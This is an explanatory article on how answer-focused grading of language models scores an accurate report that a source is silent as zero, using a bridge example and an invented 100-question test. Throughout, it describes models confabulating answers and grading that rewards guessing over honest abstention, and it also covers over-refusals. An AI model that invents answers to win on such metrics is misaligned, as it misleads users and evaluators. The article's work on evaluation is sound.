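# How answer-focused grading punishes honest admissions that a source is silent

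## When a source does not answer the question

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. People use these models to answer questions about documents such as contracts, medical guidelines and company help pages. Sometimes the document does not contain the answer, and the accurate reply is to say so. Developers usually grade models by comparing their replies with a list of expected answers, and many of these grading schemes give that reply a zero, the same mark as an invented answer. Researchers disagree about how much this affects models' behavior.

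Take an invented case. A town record contains two facts about a bridge: it opened in 1931 and it cost $48,000. Someone gives the record to a model and asks who designed the bridge. An engineer named Ruth Calloway did, but her name appears nowhere in the record. The model might reply in any of these ways:

- "The record has the bridge's opening year and cost, but it doesn't name a designer."
- "I don't know."
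- "It was probably the county engineer."
- "Thomas Hale designed it."
- "Ruth Calloway designed it."

For this question, the record is a *silent source*, a supplied text that doesn't contain the answer or let a reader derive it. A reply that the record doesn't name a designer is a *report of silence*. This is one form of *abstention*, which covers every reply that gives no answer, including a bare "I don't know". "Probably the county engineer" is an *extrapolation*. The guess is sensible, because county engineers do design bridges, but it goes beyond what the record supports. The reply naming Thomas Hale is a *confabulation*, a made-up answer that the model states as fact. The reply naming Ruth Calloway is an *answer from memory*, which the model took from its training rather than from the record. This answer is correct, but answers from memory can also be wrong. A reader who has only the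 record cannot tell the Hale reply from the Calloway reply, because the record supports neither name.

Real models give a similar range of answers. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on items in the video game Minecraft that were added to the game's online wiki after the date of the pages the models could search. One question asked how much protection copper horse armor provides. The correct figure is 4 points, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, working without any pages, answered 8 points. Qwen3 32B had the pages and replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item, so it would provide 0 points. *DeclineCraft* calls this last reply a premise denial, which for the bridge would be answering "Nobody designed it." The paper counts premise denials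 separately from abstentions because an item's absence from the available pages does not show that the item doesn't exist.

Confabulated answers also tend to be unstable, so a model might answer "Thomas Hale" one time and "William Pryce" the next. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a model that lacks the knowledge to support its answer may give incompatible answers when asked the same question several times.

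*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that helps separate deriving an answer from extrapolating one. A text is sufficient for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text. In the paper's example, a text says that Bob's mother was born in New York. That doesn't settle where Bob was born, and a model that replies "New York" has extrapolated. If the text adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, the answer follows, even though no single sentence contains it. Similarly, the town record would no longer be silent if it said that Ruth Calloway designed every bridge the town opened before 1940. The definition does not require the text to be correct, so a record that wrongly credits the mayor is mistaken rather than silent.

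In their test, Thakur and colleagues kept questions that a model could answer only by assuming that an old game rule carries over to a new item. One such question is whether copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools accept. A guess based on the old rule may well be right, but they expect the model to abstain because neither the older pages nor the model's training establishes the answer.

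### Why a source may be silent

In the bridge case a person chose the text, but in many products software chooses it through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A RAG system searches a document collection and gives what it finds to a model, which writes the answer. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, drawing on systems for research, teaching and biomedicine. Beforehand, the system splits each document into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system converts it too and looks for the chunks with the closest embeddings. It then ranks those chunks and puts as many as it can into the text the model reads.

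A model can fail to receive a fact even when the collection being searched contains it. Barnett and colleagues found cases in which the right document ranked too low for the system to return it, and others in which the search found the document but a later step left it out when trimming the results to fit. In either case, the town archive holds Calloway's name, but the model receives a page without it. When Thakur and colleagues tested their own search on questions that the collection could answer, it returned the passage each question was based on 91% of the time. The model received the other 9% of questions without that passage.

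A source that does not answer the question usually still looks relevant, because the system selects sources that resemble the question. This makes it harder to reject than a page about an unrelated subject. Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) built a test around such sources in *ELOQ*. One question is how Justin Jefferson's catching ability influenced the Minnesota Vikings' decision to pick him in the first round of the 2020 American football draft, but the accompanying news article contains nothing about that decision.

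Sometimes the search works but the collection lacks the fact. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a system that fills in application forms from documents a student uploads. A form may include a question about felony convictions when the student has uploaded no legal papers. In such cases, the system instructs its model to return a fixed code, and then asks the student. In automated testing, it flagged roughly 15 to 20% of form questions as unanswerable, though some of these may have had answers in the student's files that the search missed.

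It may also be that nobody wrote the fact down, or that nobody published it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives unlisted birthdays as an example of questions that will stay unanswerable no matter how good search becomes.

A model that has only one page can't directly tell these causes apart. It can accurately report "The page I have doesn't name the designer," which is true whatever the cause, but not "No record of the designer survives," because one page can't establish that the fact is missing everywhere. The remedies also differ. Another search may fix a bad retrieval, and a person may be able to supply what the collection lacks.

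### Three ways of not answering

"The source doesn't say" is a claim about a text, so anyone who has the text can check it. If the record does name Calloway, the claim is false and the model's response is an *over-refusal*, meaning the model declined to answer although the source contained the answer.

"I don't know" is a claim about the model, so reading the record cannot confirm or refute it. A model that learned Calloway's name in training would be right to report that the record doesn't name the designer, but wrong to reply that it doesn't know. A bare "I don't know" is also less useful to the person asking, because it doesn't tell them whether the record lacks the name or the model failed to find it.

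Models also decline to answer for reasons other than missing information. Suppose the town record contains a resident's home address and the model withholds it to protect their privacy. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, separates these grounds. A model may abstain because of the question (if it is ambiguous or lacks context, for example), because the model lacks confidence in its answer, or because an answer would conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. A benchmark that pools all refusals into one number mixes a model's caution about harm with its ability to notice a gap in a text.

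Some replies mix abstaining with answering. Wen and colleagues call replies like "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be…" partial abstentions. For example, "The record doesn't name a designer, but it was probably the county engineer" accurately reports that the record is silent, then adds an extrapolation that the model at least labels as a guess. A grader has to decide whether to score the report or the guess.

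A *closed-book question* comes without a source, so the model must answer from memory, and the only honest way to abstain is some version of "I don't know". How often a model abstains on these questions is clearly a poor guide to what it does when given a source that lacks the answer. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, abstained on 84.1% of questions without a source and on 52% once it had retrieved text. Some of that drop was what a user would want, because they counted abstentions across all questions and the text answered many of them. By contrast, Thakur and colleagues tested newer models on questions that neither the retrieved pages nor the models' training should have covered, and found that the average rate of correct abstention rose from 17.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with it.

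### Answer keys that go beyond the text

To grade thousands of replies, researchers prepare an *answer key*, which lists one or more reference answers to each question. For the bridge question, the key might contain "Ruth Calloway". A program can check whether the reply matches the key, or a second language model can judge whether the two mean the same thing.

Some answer keys allow for sources that do not answer the question. In *CLAPNQ* (2025), Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues assembled 4,946 questions with Wikipedia passages. They made nearly half of the questions unanswerable, pairing each of those with a random passage from the Wikipedia page that came with the question. They note that earlier collections of long-answer questions had largely overlooked such cases, though anyone running a RAG system should expect them.

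Other keys include an answer to every question, even those that the supplied text cannot answer. This easily happens by accident when one person writes the key and someone else gathers the documents. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), employees of one vendor, CustomGPT.ai, tested commercial RAG products. They started from 1,000 questions with known answers and collected one web page for each. They then checked the pages, found that 18 did not contain the answer, and treated those 18 questions as ones that a system should decline.

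The gap can be far larger. Joren and colleagues examined a sample of questions from Musique, a dataset that requires readers to combine several facts. They used only questions that the dataset's makers had labeled answerable, each with 20 text snippets. A model that had agreed with human labels 93% of the time classified the text as insufficient for 55.4% of the sample, though the answer key had an answer for every question. Across the datasets they studied, the strongest models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient text. Joren and colleagues think these correct answers came mostly from knowledge gained in training, along with some lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions.

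In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), who study chatbots for Singapore government policies, create the same situation on purpose. They take a question their collection can answer, remove the fact that answers it, and ask the question anyway. In one sample, the question was which Apollo mission lasted longest. The remaining material covered Apollo 11, a Space Shuttle flight and a Mars lander, but not the length of any Apollo mission. The model replied "Apollo 17", which is correct and matches the key. Foo and colleagues would have wanted it to abstain, because a policy chatbot that answers from memory will sometimes be wrong, and its users cannot tell when.

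### A test of 100 questions

In an invented test, two models receive the same text and 100 questions about it. The text answers only 80 of the questions, but the answer key has an answer for all 100. Both models get 72 of the 80 answerable questions right and 8 wrong. On the other 20, one model, the Guesser, always gives an answer and matches the key on 3. The other model, the Reporter, always replies that the text does not contain the answer.

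| | Text has the answer: right | Text has the answer: wrong | Text is silent: answer matches key | Text is silent: answer misses key | Text is silent: report of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 72 | 8 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Reporter | 72 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The two models read equally well and differ only on the 20 silent questions. The Guesser's 3 matches may come from memory or luck, and there is no way to tell which from the key. Its 17 misses are false answers that a user might act on. The Reporter's 20 replies are all true statements about the text, but none matches the key. The 20% share of silent questions was chosen for easy arithmetic, but it is plausible, since it falls between the 18 in 1,000 that Do Rosario and colleagues found and the 55.4% in Musique.

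Researchers disagree about whether to blame the grading or the models for guessing. The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that grading by accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, rewards guessing over abstaining and so keeps models guessing. Defenders of answer-focused grading can reply that people come to a model for answers, and that the Guesser's 3 correct answers deserve credit wherever they came from. *Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) locates the fault in the models themselves. It argues that they have no internal mechanism for detecting that an answer lacks grounding, so changing the grading could not turn a Guesser into a reliable Reporter.

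## How exact match, word overlap and accuracy score a report of silence

The easiest way to grade thousands of replies is to have a program compare each one with the answer key. *Exact match* gives a reply 1 if it equals a key answer after light text clean-up, and 0 otherwise. *Token F1* gives partial credit for words that the reply shares with the key. *Accuracy* is the share of questions marked correct, which under exact match is the average of the ones and zeros. The program doesn't read the source, so it can't check whether a report of silence is true.

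### Scoring the five bridge replies

The usual way to compute exact match and token F1 comes from SQuAD, a 2016 collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Hugging Face's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* changes the reply and the key answer to lower case, then deletes punctuation, the words "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. "It was probably the county engineer." becomes "it was probably county engineer". The reply is an exact match only if the two cleaned texts are identical.

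For token F1, the program counts the words that the two texts share. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reply. Recall is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the key answer. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and it is 0 when the texts share no words. If the key lists several answers, the program keeps the best score.

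Suppose the key for the bridge question is "Ruth Calloway". The table scores the five replies, followed by two shorter ones.

| Reply after clean-up | Words | Shared with key | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| record has bridges opening year and cost but it doesnt name designer | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| i dont know | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| it was probably county engineer | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
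| thomas hale designed it | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ruth calloway designed it | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| ruth calloway | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ruth hale | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Exact match gives the report of silence a zero, the same score as the invented answer "Thomas Hale". The answer from memory also fails when it comes as a full sentence, because the extra words "designed it" are not in the key. Researchers who use exact match therefore often tell the model to reply with only the answer, and "Ruth Calloway" by itself gets full marks. Shortening the report of silence to "not stated" still leaves it at zero, because it shares no words with the key.

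An invented name can outscore the report of silence. "Ruth Hale" scores 0.5 because half of it happens to be right, although no such person designed the bridge. Longer key answers produce more of these chance matches. If the key were the sentence "Ruth Calloway designed it", the Thomas Hale reply would share "designed" and "it" and score 0.5. The report of silence would score 0.125, only because it contains the word "it".

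In *Eywa*, a paper on a memory system that lets AI agents answer questions about past conversations, Joshi (2026) treats this kind of accidental credit as a fault in the metric. Joshi's list of ways evaluation can go wrong includes a metric that credits an unhelpful refusal. Scoring every refusal as zero would remove the credit for stray words, but an accurate report of silence would then earn nothing whenever the key has an answer.

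Word overlap can also favor replies that say too much. Rosenthal and colleagues used ROUGE-L, a relative of token F1 that counts shared words only when they come in the same order. Their key answers run to two or three sentences. As a baseline, they scored a copy of the whole passage as if it were a reply. On the answerable questions in their development set, this baseline got 49.5 out of 100, ahead of GPT-3.5 at 39.8 and every other model except one they had trained on their full dataset. A copied passage is never an abstention, so the baseline scored 0% on the unanswerable questions, which are reported in a separate column.

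### Accuracy on the 100 questions

In the invented test of 100 questions, the Guesser's 3 matches on questions where the source is silent bring its accuracy to 75%. The Reporter gets no credit for its 20 reports of silence and stays at 72%. The Guesser ranks first, though it gave 25 wrong answers and the Reporter gave 8.

Accuracy doesn't show this because it counts all failures the same. The Guesser's 25 failures are all false answers, while the Reporter's 28 consist of 8 false answers and 20 true statements about the text. Someone who sees only the scores of 75% and 72% would probably conclude, wrongly, that the Guesser reads slightly better.

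Token F1 could widen the gap. If 4 of the Guesser's 17 wrong names on the silent questions each had one of two words right, as "Ruth Hale" does, they would add 2 points to its average. The Reporter's replies would add nothing unless they happened to share a word with the key.

### Where the zero came from

Giving a zero for no answer made sense in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the test that popularized these scores. The researchers asked paid workers to write up to five questions about a Wikipedia paragraph and highlight the answer to each. All 107,785 questions have a key answer taken word for word from the paragraph, so a model that declined to answer had missed an answer that was there. If a model gives no answer to a question, the SQuAD scoring program prints a warning that the question "will receive score 0" and keeps it in the total.

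Partial credit also made sense. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected extra answers from other workers and scored one person's answers against the rest. People reached only 77.0% on exact match but 86.8% on F1, mostly because they disagreed about where an answer begins and ends. One might highlight "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". When everyone is choosing words from one short paragraph, an overlap usually means they found the same place. If the source doesn't contain the answer, there is no right place to find, so an overlap shows only that the guess resembles the key.

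Even in SQuAD, not everyone agreed that every question had an answer. The extra workers could leave a question unanswered, and at least one did so for 2.6% of the development and test questions, though some of them may have missed the answer. The 2018 version, SQuAD 2.0, added questions that the passage does not answer.

Tests of RAG systems often take their questions and answer key from an older dataset but use a search to choose the passages, so the key stays the same whatever the search returns. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that the search may miss the passage with the answer, which makes the question unanswerable from what the model has. They asked people to check the three passages retrieved for each of 40 answerable questions, and for 4 of the questions none of the passages was relevant. The search had also found relevant passages for 5 of the 10 questions labeled unanswerable.

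Thakur and colleagues have the same problem on a larger scale. Their search missed the target passage for 9% of answerable questions, about 63 of 700, but the key still lists an answer for each. Some models may answer correctly from memory or from another passage, but a model that accurately reports that its passages lack the fact scores zero.

That zero is a reasonable grade for the whole system, since the user asked something the collection could answer and didn't get the answer. But it is misleading as a grade for the model, which responded correctly after the search failed, and a single score can't show which part of the system to fix.

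### How current tests count abstentions

Some tests used in 2025 and 2026 still count abstentions as zeros in the average, but several also measure them separately. Thakur and colleagues have three judge models score each reply to an answerable question as 1, 0.5 or 0, and an abstention gets the same 0 as a wrong answer. They also report how often a model abstains on the unanswerable questions and how often it attempts the answerable ones. The second rate would be low for a model that declines too often.

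Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, asks models the same questions with different sets of passages. Some sets support the answer, some lack it, and some include a passage that Setiawan edited to support a wrong answer. Abstentions get zero on exact match and token F1, even when the passages lack the answer and abstaining is the only correct behavior. Setiawan therefore also measures how often a model answers when it should abstain, and how often it abstains on questions that it answered correctly with good passages. These measures can contradict exact match and token F1. A model that ignores the edited passage and gives the original key answer matches the key but is counted as failing to abstain.

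DocVQA, a widely used test on images of single pages, has no separate measure. Its scoring rule, given in *Keep Images in Sight* (2026), compares spelling instead of whole words. The program counts the fewest single-character changes that would turn the reply into the key answer (the edit distance) and divides that count by the length of the longer text. The score is 1 minus that fraction, or 0 if the fraction is one half or more. If the bridge question appeared in such a test, "Ruth Holloway" would differ from "Ruth Calloway" by 2 characters out of 13 and score 0.85. A report of silence would need far more changes and score 0.

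This rule is meant to forgive small errors in reading scanned text, but Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Where is this coming from?* that it can't tell an answer on the page from an invented one. For a key of "up to 12 milligrams", the misreading "up to 1z milligrams" scores 0.95, while the correct "up to 12 mgs" scores much lower. They propose adding credit for answers that appear near the right place on the page. Their method assumes that the page contains the answer, so a report of silence would normally score zero under it too. That does little harm on DocVQA, which has no deliberately unanswerable questions, but it would matter if the same rule were used on a collection that has them.

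DocVQA2026, a newer competition on document images, includes some questions that the documents don't answer. In *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains*, Llabrés, Serra Ortega and colleagues (2026) made "Unknown" the correct answer to 5 of the 80 validation questions and to a similar share of the 160 test questions. Each reply scores 1 or 0, and the final score is plain accuracy over all questions. A model can earn full credit on the unanswerable questions, but only if its reply matches "Unknown" almost letter for letter, so "The document doesn't say" scores 0. The instructions for the baseline models do tell them to reply "Unknown" in such cases.

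This credit has a limited effect on scores because the source is silent on only a small share of the questions. A program that always answered "Unknown" would score about 6%, higher than three of the systems in the results but far below the winning system's 60%. Because the score averages all the questions together, a reader can't tell whether a system with a middling score is good at noticing gaps or at finding answers.

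*MMLONGBENCH-DOC* (Ma, Zang and colleagues, 2024) gives much more weight to silence. The test, still in use in 2026, has 1,082 questions about PDF documents that average 47.5 pages, and the correct answer to 223 of them is "Not answerable". GPT-4o reduces each reply to a short answer before a program scores it, so a report of silence becomes "Not answerable" however it is worded. If the reply is only that the model can't read the document, GPT-4o records "Fail to answer" instead, and the model gets no credit for reporting silence.

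Reports of silence are scored correctly only if the answer key is right. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) gives examples of errors in this key. One question asks what percentage of survey respondents use the internet more than twice a month. The keyed answer is "Not answerable", but the document gives three figures that add up to 18%. A model that answers 18% therefore gets a zero, while one that wrongly reports silence gets full credit. Another question, about health effects in India and Thailand, is paired with the wrong document.

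The table below compares these tests. The third column covers cases where the answer key contains an ordinary answer, and the last column covers cases where the test's makers intend the model to abstain.

| Test | What the model reads | Abstention when the key has an answer | Abstention when the model should abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | Retrieved wiki passages | Scores zero | Counted separately |
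| Setiawan | Sets of Wikipedia passages | Scores zero; some results drop it | Scores zero on exact match and F1; also counted separately |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | One passage or several retrieved ones | Scores near zero; one comparison drops it | Counted separately |
| DocVQA, as in *Keep Images in Sight* | Image of one page | Scores zero | No such questions |
| Llabrés and colleagues | Document images | Scores zero | "Unknown" scores 1 in the same average |
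| Ma and colleagues | Long PDF documents | Scores zero | Full credit in accuracy |

### How dropping abstentions changes the ranking

Researchers can also exclude abstentions and calculate accuracy only on the questions a model answered. On the 100-question test, the Guesser answered every question, so its score stays at 75%. The Reporter got 72 of its 80 answers right, so its score is 90%. It now ranks above the Guesser, although neither model's replies have changed.

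This happened to two models that Rosenthal and colleagues trained. One learned from search results that always included the correct passage, and the other learned from single passages without search. Both then answered questions using retrieved passages. Across all answerable questions in the development set, the search-trained model scored 33.3 on ROUGE-L and the passage-trained model scored 42.8. Counting only the questions each model answered, the search-trained model scored higher, 51.6 to 46.7.

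The search-trained model answered only a little more than half of the answerable questions. Some of its abstentions were probably accurate, because the search had missed the passage, and others were over-refusals. It also correctly declined 78.8% of the unanswerable questions, against 40.1% for the other model. Whether it is the better model depends on how much a missing answer harms a user compared with an unsupported one, which neither average measures.

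Dropping abstentions from the average can reward a model for answering only easy questions. Suppose a third model, the Picker, answers only the 10 easiest of the 100 questions and gets them all right. It scores 100% and beats both the Guesser and the Reporter, even though it leaves 90 questions unanswered. An average over answered questions therefore needs to appear with the share of questions the model answered.

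Dropping unanswered questions from the score is safer when the aim is to check the test rather than rank models. Setiawan replaced two of five supporting passages with irrelevant ones and needed to know whether this made the questions unanswerable. Exact match among answered questions fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%, which suggests that the questions were still answerable.

Ma and colleagues combine the two approaches in a score they also call F1, though it counts questions instead of words. Precision is the credit a model earns on answerable questions divided by the number of questions it did not call unanswerable. Recall is the same credit divided by the number of answerable questions. Precision leaves out abstentions, as an average over answered questions does, but an over-refusal still lowers recall.

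Suppose the key to the 100-question test said "Not answerable" for the 20 silent questions. The scores would be:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 over questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 72% | 72 ÷ 100 = 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Reporter | 92% | 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90 | 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Picker | 30% | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.00 | 10 ÷ 80 = 0.13 | 0.22 |

The choice between accuracy and this F1 changed a ranking in the 2024 results. When models were given text that software had extracted from the pages, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4o on accuracy (31.2% to 30.1%) but lost on F1 (24.8% to 30.5%). Gemini correctly declined 73.4% of the unanswerable questions, against 18.6% for GPT-4o, but did much worse on questions that the documents answered. Each correct "Not answerable" raised its accuracy, but helped its F1 only by avoiding the loss of precision that a wrong answer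 would have caused.

Because so many questions are unanswerable, a program that always replied "Not answerable" would get 20.6% accuracy, more than any of the open-source vision models in those results, but its F1 would be zero. *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) uses F1 for this test but plain accuracy for LongBench v2, another long-document test.

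## How judge models and their rubrics score a report of silence

Exact match handles full-sentence replies badly, so researchers often use a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's replies, usually by a written rubric. A judge can compare a reply with the answer key. It can also check whether a report of silence is true, but only if it has the source and the rubric includes that check.

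### What a judge reads

Grading a reply usually takes four steps:

1. A program fills in a template with the question and the reply. Depending on the test, it adds the answer key, the source, or both.
2. The program sends the judge this text along with the rubric, which defines each possible grade.
3. The judge writes down its reasons and then picks a grade.
4. The program turns the grade into a number and averages the numbers over all replies.

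Suppose the judge has the bridge question, the key "Ruth Calloway" and a reply that the record doesn't name a designer. If the rubric scores whether the reply matches the key, the judge will mark it wrong. If the judge also has the town record, and the rubric scores whether the reply is accurate, it can check that the record contains only a year and a cost and mark the same reply right.

A rubric can make a judge ignore a source it has been given. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a model evaluation tool, and its page *Anthropic Claude 3.5 Haiku* lists the instructions AWS gives one judge. This judge receives the tested model's whole prompt, including the source if the developer put it there. Under the correctness rubric, however, the judge must decide "based solely on the ground truth answer", meaning the key. The completeness rubric, by contrast, counts a reply as complete if it acknowledges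 a real lack of information and as incomplete if it claims a lack when the text has enough. A third rubric, for faithfulness, measures how much of the reply the text supports.

The table applies these rubrics to the bridge question, assuming the prompt restricts the model to the record. The scores follow the rubrics' wording, and a real judge might score differently.

| Record | Reply | Correctness (0–2) | Completeness (0–4) | Faithfulness (0–4) |
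|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | "The record doesn't name a designer" | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Silent | "Ruth Calloway designed it" | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Silent | "Thomas Hale designed it" | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Names Calloway | "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The invented name gets full marks for completeness because the judge's instructions for that score are to disregard accuracy. Only the report of silence gets full marks for both completeness and faithfulness, so a developer could identify it by reading those two scores together. A developer who looks only at correctness would see a zero for the report of silence, the invented name and the needless "I don't know".

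The faithfulness scores also depend on the prompt. If the prompt doesn't tell the model to rely on the record, the rubric lets the model use its own knowledge, and both names could pass as faithful because neither contradicts the record.

### Scales that reward helpfulness

Many judges grade general helpfulness instead of checking replies against a source. *WildBench* (2024) tests models on difficult requests from real users. GPT-4-Turbo, the judge, reads the conversation, the reply and a checklist for that request. It lists the reply's strengths and weaknesses, then scores it from 1 to 10. A reply that "does not help the user solve the problem meaningfully" gets 3 or 4. A "fair" reply gets 5 or 6 even if it has problems such as factual errors or hallucinations.

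Kalai and colleagues point out that under this wording "I don't know" may score 3 or 4, below a reply with factual errors. *WildBench* then subtracts 5 from each score and doubles the result, which widens the gap. "I don't know" then counts as −4 or −2 in the model's average, while the flawed reply counts as 0 or 2.

This interpretation comes from reading the rubric, without measuring how the judge scores. The judge might score an accurate report of silence higher than a bare "I don't know" because the report is more useful to the person asking. The score could also depend on the checklist, since the report would lose credit on an item such as "names the designer" but gain it on "notes that the record gives no designer".

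Adding judges probably wouldn't change the ordering. *WildBench* tried GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral-Large as judges with the same scale and got very similar results from all three. The scale does reflect people's preferences overall. Across 14 models, its scores correlated at 0.94 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' replies. But those ratings cover many kinds of requests, so the correlation doesn't show how voters would treat an honest "I don't know".

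*RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025), which describes an entry in a competition for RAG systems, uses a scale with a separate grade for abstentions. The judge receives the question, the reply, the retrieved documents and, if there is one, the answer key. It gives 2 for a correct answer with nothing irrelevant, 1 for a useful answer with some irrelevant content, 0 for no answer (such as "I don't know") and −1 for a reply that doesn't answer the question at all. An abstention scores higher than an irrelevant reply, but an over-refusal gets the same 0 as a justified abstention, even though the judge has the documents it would need to tell them apart.

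The rubric has no grade for an answer that addresses the question but is wrong, and the ranking on the invented test of 100 questions depends on how the judge scores such answers. If it gives them −1 and every correct answer 2, the Guesser totals 125 points and the Reporter 136. If it gives the wrong answers 0 instead, the Guesser totals 150 and the Reporter 144.

### When an honest reply counts as noncommittal

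Ragas is a software library for grading RAG systems. One of its metrics, answer relevancy, measures how well a reply fits the question. Ragas' *Response Relevancy* explains the calculation. A judge reads the reply and writes three questions that it might be answering. The program converts these questions and the original one into embeddings and computes the cosine similarity between each new question and the original. This number is close to 1 when two questions mean nearly the same thing. The score is the average of the three:

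answer relevancy = (similarity₁ + similarity₂ + similarity₃) ÷ 3

A judge given "Thomas Hale designed the bridge" would probably write "Who designed the bridge?" three times, giving a score near 1. The metric does not check facts, so the invented name scores as well as the real one would. In the documentation's example, a reply giving the date of the first Super Bowl scores 0.92.

*All for law and law for all* (2025), a study of RAG for legal documents, found a further step in the code that the documentation page doesn't mention. The judge also labels the reply as committal or noncommittal, and the code multiplies a noncommittal reply's score by 0. *RAGASのプロンプトを理解する* (2025), a Japanese guide to the library's prompts, reproduces the wording, which defines a noncommittal answer as "evasive, vague, or ambiguous" and gives "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" as examples.

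The guide also explains that without the extra step, an admission of ignorance that repeats the question would get a high score. For example, if a model replies that it doesn't know whether Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain, the judge can reconstruct the question almost perfectly from that reply.

It is less clear how the judge would score a report of silence, such as "The record has the bridge's opening year and cost, but it doesn't name a designer." That report is neither vague nor ambiguous, but a judge following one of the worked examples in its instructions might well label it noncommittal. In that example, the reply gives a 2022 information cutoff as the reason for not knowing a 2023 smartphone's main feature. The example labels the reply noncommittal even though the reason is specific.

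The label can also change between runs. The judge assigns it each time it writes a question, and the score becomes 0 only if all three labels are noncommittal. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy* copies this rule in its version of the metric. If only two of the three labels are noncommittal, the reply keeps its full average, so the same report of silence could score 0.9 in one run and 0 in the next.

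The judge assigns the label from the reply alone. It can't check whether the source contains the answer, so it can't distinguish an accurate report of silence from an over-refusal in the same words.

Multiplying the scores of noncommittal replies by 0 can dominate the results. *All for law and law for all* compared two prompts for a system that answers questions about legal documents, including nondisclosure agreements. On a sample of questions about those agreements, both prompts scored around 0.9 without the multiplication, so the metric mainly reflected how often each prompt led to a noncommittal reply. Such replies became rarer as the system retrieved more passages. Every question had its answer in a single document, but a search that returns few passages can miss the right one, so some of the zeros may have gone to replies that accurately said the retrieved text lacked the answer.

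*RAGASのプロンプトを理解する* also describes the library's answer correctness metric, which breaks a reply into statements and compares them with the key. A statement that the key supports is a true positive, and any other statement in the reply is a false positive. The report about the bridge makes three statements: the record has the opening year, it has the cost, and it does not name a designer. All three are true, but they count as false positives because none is in the key. The missing statement about Ruth Calloway counts as a false negative.

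A separate faithfulness metric in the same library does give the judge the source, and the judge checks whether each statement "can be directly inferred based on the context". A judge could infer that the record names no designer, but none of the worked examples includes a statement about what a text lacks, so the judge has to work out how to handle one.

### Full marks for an empty refusal

Judges of faithfulness can make the opposite mistake and reward a model for not answering. The AWS faithfulness rubric contains the instruction "Label an evasive response as faithful." On the 100-question test, a model that always replied "I don't know" would get the top faithfulness score on every question. The Reporter, which got 72 questions right, would rank below that model if any of its 8 wrong answers went beyond the text. The rule makes sense if the only aim is to count unsupported claims, since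 "I don't know" contains none.

DataRobot, a company that sells AI software, has a faithfulness test that handles reports of silence more directly. The prompt tells the model to use only the supplied text and to say so if the answer isn't there. The judge gives 1 to a reply that the text supports and 0 to one that adds unsupported claims. "Ruth Calloway designed it" gets 0 when the text doesn't name her, even though it is true, because the test is meant to catch answers from memory. An accurate report of silence should get 1. But with only two grades, "I don't know" might also get 1 when the text does name Calloway, since it adds no unsupported claim.

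One way to close this loophole is to require that the reply address the request, as *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does. Its test has 1,719 requests, each with a document. Judges first decide whether the reply sufficiently addresses the request. If it doesn't, the reply is "ineligible" and counts as inaccurate even if everything in it is true. The judges also check the reply against the document and fail it for a single unsupported claim.

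In one example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this, but the reply is ineligible because it gives no reasons. All three published examples of ineligible replies are vague in this way, and none is a report of silence.

Failing a report of silence is usually fair in this test because Jacovi and colleagues had people write requests that the document could answer. "The document doesn't say" would normally be an over-refusal. If another developer used the same rule with documents that lack the answer, an accurate report would pass only if the judge thought it addressed the request. The judge would also need to see the document to know whether the report was true. Jacovi and colleagues tried one eligibility prompt that showed the judge only the request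 and another that also showed the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which introduces the second version of the test, keeps the eligibility rule but changes the judges and the prompt.

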